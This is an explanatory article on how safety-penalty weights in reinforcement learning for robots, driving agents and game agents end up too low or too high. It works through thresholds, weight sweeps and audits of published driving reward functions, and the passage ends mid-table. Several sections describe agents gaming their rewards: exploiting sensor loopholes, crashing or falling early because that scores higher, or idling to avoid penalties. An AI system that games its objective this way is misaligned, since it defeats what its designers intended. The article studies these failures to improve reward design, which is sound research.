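# Safety penalties set too low or too high: documented cases from robots, driving agents and game agents

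## What is a safety penalty, and what counts as a documented failure of its weight?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A scoring rule gives the software points for the results of its actions, and training makes the actions that earned more points more frequent. Engineers use it for walking robots, driving software and video game characters. Any of these systems can do things on the way to its goal that its designers don't want. Engineers often discourage such acts with a safety penalty, which subtracts points for each one. They have to decide how large the penalty should be, usually before anyone knows how the trained system will behave.

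### A delivery robot and its score

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to addresses in a busy district. It earns points for arriving and loses points each time it bumps into someone or something. The robot and its steering software are the *agent*, the system that acts. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as a map from each situation to a probability for every possible action, so a policy may leave some choices to chance. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the depot door to arrival, failure or the time limit. *Reward* is the score for one step, and the *return* is the total over the episode. Training aims only to raise the return, so a bump influences the policy only through the points the robot loses for it.

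A *violation* is an event that the designers wanted to prevent: a bump for this robot, a fall or a step outside a permitted area for another. The *penalty weight* is the number of points that the scoring rule subtracts for one violation, or for one unit of unsafe behaviour. With several kinds of violation the usual form is a plain sum:

total reward = task reward − (w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + …)

Each w is a weight and each v is the amount of that violation. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used this form for a video-game agent that had to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view, staying out of lava and not running out of energy. Each v is 1 while the agent is breaking the rule and 0 otherwise. Other designers use a measured quantity for v. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface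 Operations* (2026), a paper on robots for work on the Moon, considers the same formula with the power drawn by the robot's joints as an example of the quantity to penalise.

How v is defined affects how well a single weight can work. The simplest rule for driving agents subtracts a fixed number for any collision. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) object in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that this gives the same penalty for a minor knock at low speed as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. One alternative in their review multiplies the penalty by the square of the car's speed plus 0.5. With a fixed penalty, the same weight might well be too high for minor knocks and too low for hitting pedestrians.

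*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) reports that in robot locomotion, most designers who use fixed weights tune them before training, by hand or by automated search, and then keep them constant throughout. Other methods adjust the weight during training. Practice in driving research is similar. Knox and colleagues asked teams that had published driving agents how they arrived at their scoring rules, and all eight teams that described their process had used some form of trial and error.

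### Too few points, too many points

Give the delivery robot 10 points for an arrival and three ways to spend an episode. It can push through the crowd, which always gets the parcel there and causes two bumps. It can take a careful route, which beats the time limit in six episodes out of ten and causes one bump every second episode. Or it can stay at the depot. The average return of each choice depends on the weight:

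| Points lost per bump | Through the crowd | Careful route | Staying at the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 20 | −30 | −4 | 0 |

At 1 point per bump, the robot earns the most by going through the crowd, even though the sensors register every bump and it loses the points. This is an *underpriced penalty*, a weight so low that committing the violation yields more return than avoiding it. At 20 points, even the careful route loses more points than it earns, so the robot gets the highest return by never leaving. This is *paralysis*, in which the agent stops attempting the task because the penalties would exceed the reward. Only the middle weight produces the behaviour the designers wanted.

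The figures in the table are invented, and a real designer does not have them in advance. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) make this their first objection to fixed penalties in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. No formula turns a safety requirement, such as one bump per hundred deliveries, into the correct weight before training. They write that the agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too low and may fail to learn anything if it is too severe. OpenAI's announcement of the accompanying software, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives an example similar to the delivery robot, in which a self-driving car earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can be the more profitable policy.

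An agent can also learn to stay still at a penalty weight that would suit a more skilled agent. An untrained delivery robot might bump into things six times per trip. At 5 points per bump, it loses 30 points to earn 10, so staying put is better for now, but a robot that stays put gets no practice at steering. Knox and colleagues discuss this as an argument against heavy collision penalties, because the algorithm correctly learns that its present driving is not safe enough and gets stuck not moving. They think designers can avoid this, for instance by starting from a policy that already drives fairly well. A report of a motionless robot could therefore mean either that no policy could have made the task worthwhile at that weight, or that a better policy existed and training never reached it.

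Whether a safety penalty is too low or too high depends on the other terms in the score. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car behind a stationary obstacle, with a scoring rule that subtracts points for every moment without progress. If the wait is long enough, those small deductions add up to more than the collision penalty, and the car scores better by driving into the obstacle. A collision penalty that looks large can therefore still be too low. *RLVP* (2026) reports the opposite extreme, an experiment with penalties and no reward for success. Task success fell to zero in every training run, while agents without the penalty kept making progress. The paper calls this the "inaction trap", because an agent that gets no reward for success has no reason to risk a penalty of any size.

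### Faults that a different weight would not repair

Some unsafe behaviour looks like the result of a low weight but has another cause, such as a *missing penalty*, where the designers never scored the violation. For example, the delivery robot might drive over flower beds because the formula contains no term for them. Knox and colleagues describe a driving agent that gets points for progress but none for passenger comfort, and so may learn to accelerate and brake harshly. A missing penalty is mathematically the same as a weight of zero, but it calls for a different repair because nobody thought of the term, whereas a low weight is a badly chosen number.

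Another is a *loophole*, where the violation occurs but the scoring rule fails to detect it. If a robot's bump sensor covers only its front, the robot may learn to travel backwards. It still hits people, but v stays at 0, so the penalty is 0 whatever the weight. Loopholes belong to a wider family that *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes as behaviour that meets an objective as written without producing the outcome its designers intended. In one of its examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but it earned points for the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the red block over. A penalty set too low arguably fits that description as well, so the label "specification gaming" does not settle whether a weight was at fault. The weight was too low if the system detected the violation and subtracted the points, and the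 agent carried on because it still gained more points than it lost.

A penalty can also fail because of the formula around it. The lunar-robot paper analyses a training method that multiplies the whole reward by (1 − δ), where δ rises towards 1 as the robot breaks a limit. The multiplication was meant to discourage violations, but it also shrinks any penalty inside the reward. A robot that breaks a limit while drawing too much power therefore receives a smaller power penalty, and once δ reaches 1 it receives none, however large the weight. The paper's remedy is a form of reward in which the multiplication can only lower the return. This is an argument from the algebra rather than an observed failure, but it is a reason not to assume the weight is wrong whenever a penalty is ineffective.

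### What a case has to show

A failure of a weight counts as documented if the source reports the weight or at least a change in it, somebody observed or measured the agent's behaviour, and the source links that behaviour to the weight. The link matters because agents crash and stand still for many reasons. Roy and colleagues point out that current algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best policy, so an agent can misbehave even under a good scoring rule.

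A report can be believable without documenting a failure. After its example of the reckless car, OpenAI says it had seen such behaviour before when training agents without constraints, but it gives neither the penalties used nor the number of collisions. Many other failures have probably left no usable record. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described its scoring rule and the other settings needed to interpret it, such as the conditions that end an episode. For the other nine, they had to write to the authors.

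The strongest evidence comes from *weight sweeps*, which are sets of training runs that are identical except for the penalty weight. If behaviour changes steadily as the weight increases, the weight is probably the cause.

Chance is the main rival explanation, so the better sweeps repeat each weight with several *seeds*. A seed is the random starting point of a training run, and it determines such things as the agent's first random movements. Comparing runs that share a weight but have different seeds shows how much results vary by chance alone.

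Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough sweep of this kind in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated robots on eight tasks, using 25 fixed weights and ten seeds per weight, for a total of 2,000 runs. The weights ran from 0.1 to 10, on a scale where 1 gives the task and the penalty equal influence on training. A weight of 1 may mean something different in another project. On six tasks, both the task return and the amount of unsafe behaviour fell as the weight rose. The other two showed the same pattern except for small stretches where the return rose slightly, which may be an artefact of averaging over noisy runs.

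Results also varied widely between runs. In one task, a simulated robot called Ant has to move as fast as it can without exceeding a speed limit. Ten runs with the same penalty weight had an average return of about −2,600 and a standard deviation of about 6,700. A single run could have made that weight look harmless or ruinous, so a sweep with only one seed per weight deserves less trust.

Sweeps can also show where the choice of weight hardly matters. Roy and colleagues tried seven weights for the rule about looking at the marker, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. All seven produced an agent that obeyed, because looking at a marker barely interferes with walking to a goal. Avoiding lava does interfere, and when they added the lava rule and trained agents with all 49 combinations of the two weights, only two combinations produced an agent that followed both rules and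 was still good at reaching the goal. A weight is hard to set when the safe behaviour conflicts with the task, and most of the recorded failures are likely to involve such conflicts.

Sweeping the weight can also reveal paralysis. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a case that meets all three conditions, from a game in which agents had to remove patterns of cells without disturbing others. Once the weight passed roughly 0.35, performance dropped quickly and the damage soon fell to almost nothing, because the agents had stopped doing the task.

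Developers' accounts of a single project come next. In these, a team reports that its agent did something unwanted at one weight and that the behaviour changed when the team changed the weight. Such accounts can also meet the three conditions, and they often concern more realistic machines that would be impractical to train hundreds of times in a sweep. They are weaker evidence in one respect, because a team in the middle of a project rarely changes one thing at a time.

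Calculations on a published reward function are weaker still, at least as evidence about behaviour. Knox and colleagues took nine reward functions for driving agents and calculated the return for two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. The arithmetic is exact and repeatable, but it shows only what a reward function rewards, and an agent trained on it may never have learned to exploit it. A calculation therefore meets the first condition but only predicts the second.

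Incidents with unknown penalty weights are the weakest evidence. A delivery robot that clips a pedestrian or blocks a pavement for an hour may have a badly set penalty, but it could just as easily have a dirty camera or software that wasn't trained with rewards. Until someone publishes the weight or an investigation recovers it, the incident shows that the behaviour occurred, but the cause remains uncertain.

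## How large must a penalty be to stop a violation without stopping the task?

A workable penalty weight is large enough to deter the violation but small enough that the agent still attempts the task.

Suppose a violation, such as cutting a corner, gains the agent g points of task reward and adds v violations to the episode. With a penalty weight of w, the agent profits whenever g is larger than w × v. The weight stops the violation only if

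w > g / v

Now suppose that an attempt at the task earns R points on average before penalties, and that the agent currently commits n violations per attempt. If doing nothing scores 0, an attempt is worth making only while R is larger than w × n, so the weight also has to satisfy

w < R / n

For the delivery robot, pushing through the crowd earned 4 more points than the careful route and caused 1.5 more bumps, so the lower threshold is 4/1.5, or about 2.7. The careful route earned 6 points and caused half a bump, so the upper threshold is 6/0.5, or 12. The weight of 5 worked because it lies between them. Solving the second inequality for n instead of w gives the agent's *indifference point*, the accident rate at which acting and doing nothing score the same.

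### When a beginner has no workable weight

The smallest penalty that stops a violation depends on the task, but the largest penalty that still lets the agent attempt the task also depends on how clumsy the agent currently is. Sometimes no penalty meets both limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success earns 10 points and a shortcut with one violation earns 2 more. The penalty must exceed 2 points per violation to stop the shortcut. But a beginner who commits 8 violations per attempt will try only if the penalty is below 1.25 points, because 8 penalties must total less than 10 points. No fixed penalty can do both until the agent commits fewer than 5 violations per attempt.

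| Violations per attempt | Agent tries only if the weight is below | Shortcut stops only if the weight is above | Weights that do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.25 | 2 | none |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | none |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 to 2.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 to 10 |

At a weight of 1.2, the beginner earns 0.4 points per attempt, so it has a reason to practise. Once it is skilled, it takes the shortcut, because it gains 2 points and loses only 1.2. A weight of 2.4 would suit an agent that commits 4 violations, but the beginner would lose 9.2 points per attempt. Like the untrained delivery robot, it would do best by staying put. A *penalty curriculum* is meant to avoid both problems by starting with a low weight and raising it as the agent improves.

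The illustration optimistically assumes that every attempt by the beginner succeeds. If only half do, the average reward is 5, the upper threshold drops to 0.625, and violations have to fall below 2.5 per attempt before a fixed weight can work. If every attempt succeeds, a 7-point penalty for an idle episode would raise the beginner's upper threshold to 17/8, or about 2.1, and open a narrow range of workable weights above 2. But penalizing idleness also makes other ways of not idling more attractive, as with the car that scores better by driving into an obstacle than by waiting behind it.

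The thresholds show which behaviour scores higher, but training may not follow them exactly. Learning algorithms try some actions at random, so an agent whose penalty is above the upper threshold may keep attempting the task for a while and improve enough that attempting it scores higher than avoiding it.

### When the violation comes after the mistake

A car can be certain to hit a pedestrian a second before it does so. No violation has happened yet, but no braking or steering can prevent one. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such a situation *irrecoverable*. The penalty has to influence the decision that led into it, which may lie many steps before the crash. They prove that an optimal agent will never enter an irrecoverable situation if

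C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

The symbols have the following meanings:

- r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest task rewards the agent can get in one step.
- γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A point that arrives t steps from now counts as γ^t points.
- H is the largest number of steps that can pass between the point of no return and the violation.
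- C is the penalty for each step after the violation. In the mathematics the agent stays in the failed state for ever and loses C at every step.

The proof compares the best possible outcome of a fatal mistake with the worst possible outcome of staying safe. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, an agent that makes the mistake can collect at most 1 point per step for 10 steps, or about 9.6 points after discounting. It then loses C at every step forever, a discounted total of about 90.4 × C. An agent that stays safe earns at least 0. The mistake is therefore the worse choice if 90.4 × C is more than 9.6, so C must exceed about 0.11. With H = 100, the agent can collect about 63.4 points before the failure, and the later penalties total only 36.6 × C, so C must exceed about 1.73. A longer delay raises the necessary penalty because the agent has more time to earn rewards and because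 discounting shrinks the later penalties.

A C of 0.11 looks small only because the agent incurs it at every step. A designer who instead ends the episode at the violation and subtracts a single penalty has to use C / (1 − γ), which is about 10.6 points for H = 10 and 173 for H = 100. Subtracting 0.11 once would set the penalty a hundred times too low.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The same action in the same situation must always have the same result. The designers must have specified every state that counts as a violation, and H must be finite. The agent must have a safe action that leads to a state from which it can stay safe indefinitely. It must also have finished learning and found the best policy. Under these assumptions there is no upper threshold, because an optimal agent never incurs the penalty and so behaves the same however large C is.

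Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated robots that had to move forward. Three had to avoid falling over, and the fourth had to keep its head off the ground. A learned model of the robot's movements predicted 10 steps ahead, and the program calculated C from the formula, using the smallest and largest rewards it had seen so far. Over five seeds, this method matched or beat the returns of several competing safety methods with a fraction of their violations. In a separate comparison, they set C by hand and found that larger values led to substantially fewer violations, but the robots took longer to learn to earn rewards.

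A recent driving paper uses the same form of bound. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, train a driving agent with a signal they call fear, which combines the predicted chance of a violation with the prediction model's uncertainty. Training subtracts λ points per unit of fear, where λ is a weight that the program adjusts as it goes. A safe but frightening route therefore loses points, and the crash penalty has to be larger to remain the worst outcome. Their penalty, a lump sum that they call c*, is

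c* = (r_max − r_min) / (γ^H × (1 − γ)) + λ / γ^H − r_max / (1 − γ)

for fear values that span a range of at most 1. With the numbers used above and λ = 0, this gives the same 10.6 points. With λ = 1 it gives about 11.7. That extra margin may be too thin. The derivation counts the fear term once per trajectory, whereas the agent's value estimates subtract it at every step, so a long, safe and frightening drive could lose far more than λ points.

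In simulated traffic built from Waymo's driving recordings and altered to make it more dangerous, their agent collided in 13.2% of test scenarios, compared with 43.8% for an agent trained with a standard algorithm. This gap can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because their method also hands control to an expert driving program when fear is high and then learns from what the expert did. Collisions can remain despite a guarantee about the optimal policy, because the guarantee does not cover the policy that training finds.

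### How charges at every step reward an early end

Thomas and colleagues' bound also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If a designer lowers every task reward by 1 point, so that rewards run from −1 to 0, the necessary C for H = 10 rises from 0.11 to 1.11. A safe agent can now lose up to 1 point per step, so it must lose more than that for failing. Many training programs end the episode after a failure and deduct nothing further, so the agent can escape all later deductions by failing.

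Suppose a walking robot loses 1 point per step for strain on its joints, needs 50 steps to reach its goal, and gets 20 points for arriving. The full walk scores 20 − 50 = −30. If the robot throws itself to the ground at step 5 and the fall ends the episode, it scores −5. Falling scores 25 points more than walking, so the fall penalty must exceed 25. If the designers then double the strain penalty to protect the joints, the full walk scores −80 and the early fall −10. The fall penalty must now exceed 70, so a penalty of 30, which was enough before the change, is too low after it.

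A common countermeasure is an *alive bonus*, a constant reward for every step before the episode ends. In the example, a bonus of 1 point per step would cancel the strain penalty, so the full walk would score 20 and the early fall 0. Thomas and colleagues removed the alive bonus from the standard versions of their robot tasks because it already rewards the robot for staying safe, which would have made the effect of C harder to isolate. A safety penalty that is too small on its own can look sufficient when combined with an alive bonus.

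*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of the early-ending effect. An agent can reach an unsafe state in one step or its goal in two, and it loses 1 point for each ordinary step. If it also loses 1 point for entering the unsafe state, the best policy is to go there every time, since the agent loses 1 point instead of 2. The goal becomes the better choice only when the penalty exceeds 2 points.

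They also trained a simulated robot on a harder version of a Safety Gym task, in which it had to reach a goal among obstacles and any collision ended the episode with a 1-point penalty. With a standard learning algorithm, the robot collected reward quickly on short, risky paths and often crashed. When the researchers replaced the 1-point penalty with one that the program estimated during training, the failure rate fell dramatically. The robot still reached goals, but its returns were lower because the reward also counted movement towards the goal, and safer routes earned less of it. The results are averages over ten seeds and the two methods differed only in the penalty, so this is fairly good evidence that 1 point was too low.

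### Why random slips call for a larger penalty

The ROSARL paper measured the penalty's effect most clearly in a *gridworld*, a small map of squares on which the agent moves one square at a time. The agent had to get round a wall to a goal square without entering a lava square. Entering the lava ended the episode. The agent received 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 points per step. A random move replaced its chosen move with a probability of 0.25. The researchers varied the lava penalty from 0 to 5 points and averaged the results over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes each.

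With small penalties, the agent settled on unsafe policies, and its episodes ended early in the lava. Larger penalties made it fail less often but take longer to settle on a policy. The published curves are rescaled to a common range, so they show the direction of these changes but not how many extra steps a given penalty added. The paper reports no paralysis at large penalties. A likely reason is that an agent standing still would keep losing 0.1 points per step.

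The researchers then varied the probability of a slip from 0 to 0.5 and let the program estimate the penalty. Without slips, a small penalty was enough to minimize failures. With more slips, the program estimated larger penalties and the agent took longer, safer routes. Failures still became more frequent, because the agent started next to the lava and could slip into it whatever it did.

The lower threshold explains why. Without slips, an agent can walk right beside the lava and never touch it, so the penalty only has to stop it from stepping in on purpose. With slips, the walk beside the lava is a gamble, and the penalty has to make a detour worthwhile. Suppose the detour takes four extra steps, which cost 0.4 points, and lowers the chance of ending in the lava by d. A fall costs the penalty w plus the 1 point for the goal that the agent no longer reaches. Leaving aside the steps that a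 fall saves, the detour pays if

d × (w + 1) > 0.4

w has to exceed 1 if the detour lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, and 7 if it lowers the risk by only 5. The detour reduces the expected penalty only in proportion to the risk it removes, so the penalty must be larger when the agent's choices have less effect on the outcome.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues turn this into a general formula for what they call the *Minmax penalty*, the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy as safe as possible whatever the task rewards are:

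Minmax penalty = (highest reward − lowest reward) × diameter / controllability

If the lowest ordinary reward is a larger loss than this, the formula uses that loss instead. The *diameter* is the longest average time to reach an end state among policies that eventually finish. *Controllability* measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. It is 1 when nothing is random and approaches 0 as outcomes depend more on chance. In the two-step example, the rewards span 1 point, the diameter is 2 and controllability is 1, so the formula gives the penalty of 2 found above.

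The 2023 paper presented this formula as an exact threshold. In a 2024 poster also titled *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues use diameter and controllability only to set a lower and an upper limit for the right penalty. They also state that calculating it accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as problems grow. Their program instead tracks the highest and lowest returns that the agent predicts from any situation and uses the difference as the penalty. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) develop this approach further in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*. The 2023 theory covers only violations that end the episode and treats them all as equally bad, so it offers no guidance on how much larger the penalty should be for a broken bone than for a broken vase.

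In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues also sketch an extension of their bound to random outcomes, but it must be corrected before it can be used to calculate a penalty. The extension requires a dangerous action to be clearly more likely than a safe one to end in a violation, but a remark about those two probabilities in the same appendix would rule that out.

### Why rare accidents make the learning signal noisy

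Driving requires an extremely large penalty because serious accidents are very rare, even for mediocre drivers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, consider a car learning to overtake. An episode without an accident scores between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car completes the manoeuvre and how smoothly. An accident scores −r. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the average return by p × r. When that product is much smaller than 1, the car can gain more from completing extra manoeuvres than it loses from the accidents they cause. To keep the accident probability down to p, the designers need an r far above 1/p. For the paper's example target of one accident in a billion episodes, the penalty must be far above a billion points.

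Such a penalty gives the right average, but the learning program must use a limited number of episodes, not that average, to estimate which actions to make more frequent. The paper shows that the *variance* of the return, a measure of how widely the returns from individual episodes scatter around their average, grows roughly as p × r².

In a milder case, suppose accidents happen once in 1,000 episodes and each carries a penalty of 10,000 points, which lowers the average return by 10 points. Suppose also that the program updates the policy after every 100 episodes. About nine batches in ten contain no accident, so reckless driving appears to carry no penalty. Most of the others contain exactly one, so the average penalty appears to be 100 points per episode, ten times the true figure. The variance of the penalty per episode is about 100,000, so the program would need around 100,000 episodes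 to estimate the average to within about 1 point, the typical difference in return between a good overtaking manoeuvre and a poor one.

The noise also affects actions unrelated to the accident. In the basic form of the policy gradient methods that the paper discusses, the program multiplies the adjustment for every action by the return of the whole episode. After a crash, it therefore discourages a sensible lane change at the start of the episode as strongly as the late braking at the end. Programmers usually reduce such noise by subtracting a typical return, called a baseline, from each result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this does not help much here, because the program would have to estimate the baseline from the same rare accidents.

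Whatever the penalty, a program still has to encounter accidents to learn from it. If an accident has probability p per episode, the program needs about 1/p episodes on average to encounter one. For a probability of one in a billion, that is nearly 800 years of driving at 25 seconds per episode, the length of the merging task in the same paper.

A penalty of this size would also be far above a beginner's upper threshold. If r = 10 billion and a beginner crashes in one out of a hundred overtaking attempts, it loses 100 million points per attempt on average, for a gain of at most 2. It would have to become tens of millions of times safer before overtaking raised its expected score, and until then, practising overtaking would train it to stop overtaking. For very rare accidents, a fixed penalty can therefore be both too noisy to learn from and large enough to stop a beginner from attempting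 the task.

The argument is strongest where the penalty applies only to accidents. Near misses are more frequent and carry similar information. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) makes the same point about variance and counts near misses among the valuable events. It considers estimating the policy adjustment from these events alone, since ordinary driving contributes almost nothing to the adjustment. A penalty for near misses could give a steadier signal at a much lower weight, provided that near misses predict accidents.

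Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remove accident prevention from the learned policy, which only chooses goals, such as a target speed, a position in the lane and which cars to give way to. A conventional planning program then looks for a path that serves those goals and rejects any path that leaves the road or comes too close to another vehicle's predicted position. The policy no longer needs a billion-point penalty because its reward only has to cover comfort and progress. Safety then depends on the planner's rules and its predictions of what other drivers will do. The researchers tried the design on a simulated double merge, where cars from both sides have to cross into each other's lanes, but they used proprietary software and described the result as a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment.

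## What have driving agents done when a crash cost too little or too much?

Most of the evidence that crash penalties for driving agents were set too low comes from calculations on published reward functions, while the evidence for penalties set too high comes mostly from developers' accounts of cars that stopped moving.

### Nine reward functions and three imaginary trips

The ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely came from a review of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, 13 of them from leading robotics and machine learning conferences or journals. The calculation described earlier covered only nine of the ten because a collision appears to be impossible in the other one. Knox and colleagues estimated the return of a trip that ends in a safe arrival, as well as the returns for crashing halfway and for staying parked.

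| Driving task | Points lost for a crash | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn at an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Streets full of pedestrians | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway lane choice | 10 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Town, first agents for the CARLA simulator | 0.00002 × damage | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
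| Town, agent that first imitates a driver | 50 or 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town, agent with a separate motion planner | 50 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town, end-to-end learning | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Racing video game | none | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

For the crash among pedestrians, this report uses the reward formula's value of about −2,342 instead of the −515.71 printed in the paper's appendix, because the paper's later result for this agent follows only from the formula's value.

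Crashing scores lower than staying parked in two of the tasks, the left turn and the streets full of pedestrians. It scores higher in the other seven, usually because the agent earns points for speed or progress many times per second. The end-to-end agent can earn 1 point every tenth of a second by driving at the right speed, and it loses 1 point for a crash. The CARLA agents earn 1 point per metre. If damage runs from 0 to 1, as Knox and colleagues describe it, the penalty for a total wreck is 0.00002 points, which those agents earn back in a fiftieth of a millimetre. The penalty for leaving the lane is up to 2 points, a hundred thousand times more.

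At the intersection, where a completed turn earns 1 point, a 10-point penalty makes crashing score lower than staying parked. At the roundabout, an agent driving at the best speed earns the same 10 points in 0.2 seconds.

Two of the seven are doubtful examples of a penalty set too low. The racing agent has no crash penalty, rather than a low one, and Knox and colleagues say that nobody should judge a racing game by road safety standards. For the agent with a motion planner, they assume that the target speed stays at 60 km/h while the car is parked, so the parked car loses about 6,000 points. But the agent sets its own target speed, and if nothing stops it from lowering the target towards zero, the same formula gives a parked car roughly 2,000 points, because the car earns points for keeping its distance from others. That is more than it gets for arriving, so the agent might have a reason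 to stay parked rather than to crash.

The table compares reward functions and doesn't show how often agents crashed. In all seven cases, an agent gets at least twice as much reward for arriving safely as for crashing halfway, so an agent that can arrive safely still has a good reason to do so. The published results also don't show whether the low penalties caused collisions. Eight of the ten papers added rewards to guide agents toward good driving, such as points for staying near the centre of the lane, and only three of those eight reported their agents' return. Without the return, it is hard to tell whether an agent crashed because crashing brought more reward or because it had learned badly.

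### Converting a reward function into kilometres per crash

Even if a certain crash scores below staying parked, a risky drive may score above it. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated the indifference point of each reward function. Let G stand for the return of a trip and p for the share of trips that arrive safely, with all other trips ending in a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked score the same when

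G(parked) = p × G(arriving) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arriving) − G(crash))

To convert p into a distance, note that the car completes p / (1 − p) trips for every crash and drives half a route on the trip that fails. So

kilometres per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

For the left turn, p is 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.83, so an agent that crashes in one turn out of six scores the same as an agent that waits until time runs out. The route is about 20 metres long, so the indifference point is 0.11 km per crash. For driving among pedestrians, p is about 0.96 and the route is 40 metres long, so the indifference point is 1.02 km per crash. The other seven functions have no such point, because even a certain crash scores higher than staying parked.

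To approximate how often a drunk teenager would crash, Knox and colleagues multiplied the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, an estimate of the added risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. Even the strictest of the nine functions would score driving above parking for an agent that crashes almost 2,000 times as often as that teenager.

The comparison is rough because police reports leave out many minor knocks that a simulator counts. A 20-metre route through an intersection also covers only the most dangerous part of a journey, whereas human drivers cover many easy kilometres between intersections. But neither difference comes close to making one crash in six turns acceptable.

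A simple reward function shows how large a crash penalty has to be. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre, scores 0 if it stays parked, and loses C points if it crashes, which always happens at the midpoint of the route. On a route of L kilometres, arriving scores L and crashing scores L/2 − C. If C is below L/2, even crashing scores higher than staying parked. If C is above L/2, driving and staying parked score the same on average when the car completes (C − L/2) / L trips per crash. Those trips plus the half route of the failed one add up to C kilometres, so the break-even point is one crash every C kilometres, whatever the length of the route.

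A designer who wants at least 500,000 km per crash therefore needs C = 500,000. On 10-kilometre trips, one crash would cancel the reward from 50,000 arrivals. All nine penalties are far smaller than that relative to the reward for driving.

The indifference point also depends on the score for doing nothing. The left-turn agent loses 0.01 points per step, or 1 point if it waits until time runs out. With that penalty, it needs about 5 successful turns per crash for driving to score higher than waiting. It would need about 13 if waiting had no penalty, and about 35 if waiting earned half a point. As with the car stuck behind an obstacle, the penalty for waiting makes a crash less bad relative to waiting.

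Teams working on intersections have scored running out of time in opposite ways. The agent in *Learning When to Drive in Intersections* (2019) receives 0.5 points when time runs out, so that an episode in which it never finds a gap still ends with a positive score. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) subtracted 1, 5 or 10 points for running out of time, depending on the experiment. They could penalize delay with less risk because a program blocked any move that it predicted would end in a collision. Both driving styles they trained could be learned without a collision.

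### Why teams settled on low penalties

The eight teams that described their trial and error to Knox and colleagues all wrote the reward as a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This process may favour low crash penalties, because a short test drive quickly exposes a car that doesn't move but can miss one that crashes once every thousand kilometres.

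Knox and colleagues see two other problems with trial and error. Weights tuned with one algorithm may not suit another, which makes later comparisons between algorithms unfair. They also suspect that teams train the final agent for longer than the trial agents, which would leave a weight that suited a half-trained driver in place for a much better one. They think trial and error does probably catch the most blatant loopholes before publication.

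The practical argument for keeping the penalty low is that, above some threshold, a beginner scores higher by parking than by driving. With a penalty of C = 500,000, an agent that crashes every 10 km would have to become 50,000 times safer before driving scored as well as parking.

Knox and colleagues reply that anyone making this argument is confusing the description of the task with a teaching aid. How many crashes society will accept does not depend on how well the agent currently drives, so the *true* reward function should contain the full penalty from the start. A penalty curriculum can use a smaller penalty while the agent is a beginner, as long as the schedule ends at the full value. Because the reduction is temporary, it can't change which policy is best at the end of training.

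They did not test this proposal, but list it as future work to show that agents can learn from a reward function that passes their checks. The curriculum would also have to handle the noise from rare, very large penalties, which gets worse as the weight approaches its final value.

### Self-play agents that could profit from a collision but rarely had one

The results of such an audit can be far from how agents actually behave, as a later driving project shows. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) wanted simulated road users that researchers could use to test self-driving software (*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*). They took traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings and set each car's goal to the place where its human driver had ended up. One shared policy controlled up to 64 cars in a scene, so the agents learned by driving among copies of themselves. Each episode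 lasted about 9 seconds.

An agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 points for each collision and each time it left the road. A collision did not end the episode. Adding up the points gives an unwelcome result that Cornelisse and colleagues do not discuss:

| Outcome | Return |
|---|---|
| Arrives without a collision | 1 |
| Collides once and arrives | 0.25 |
| Stays where it is | 0 |
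| Collides twice and arrives | −0.5 |

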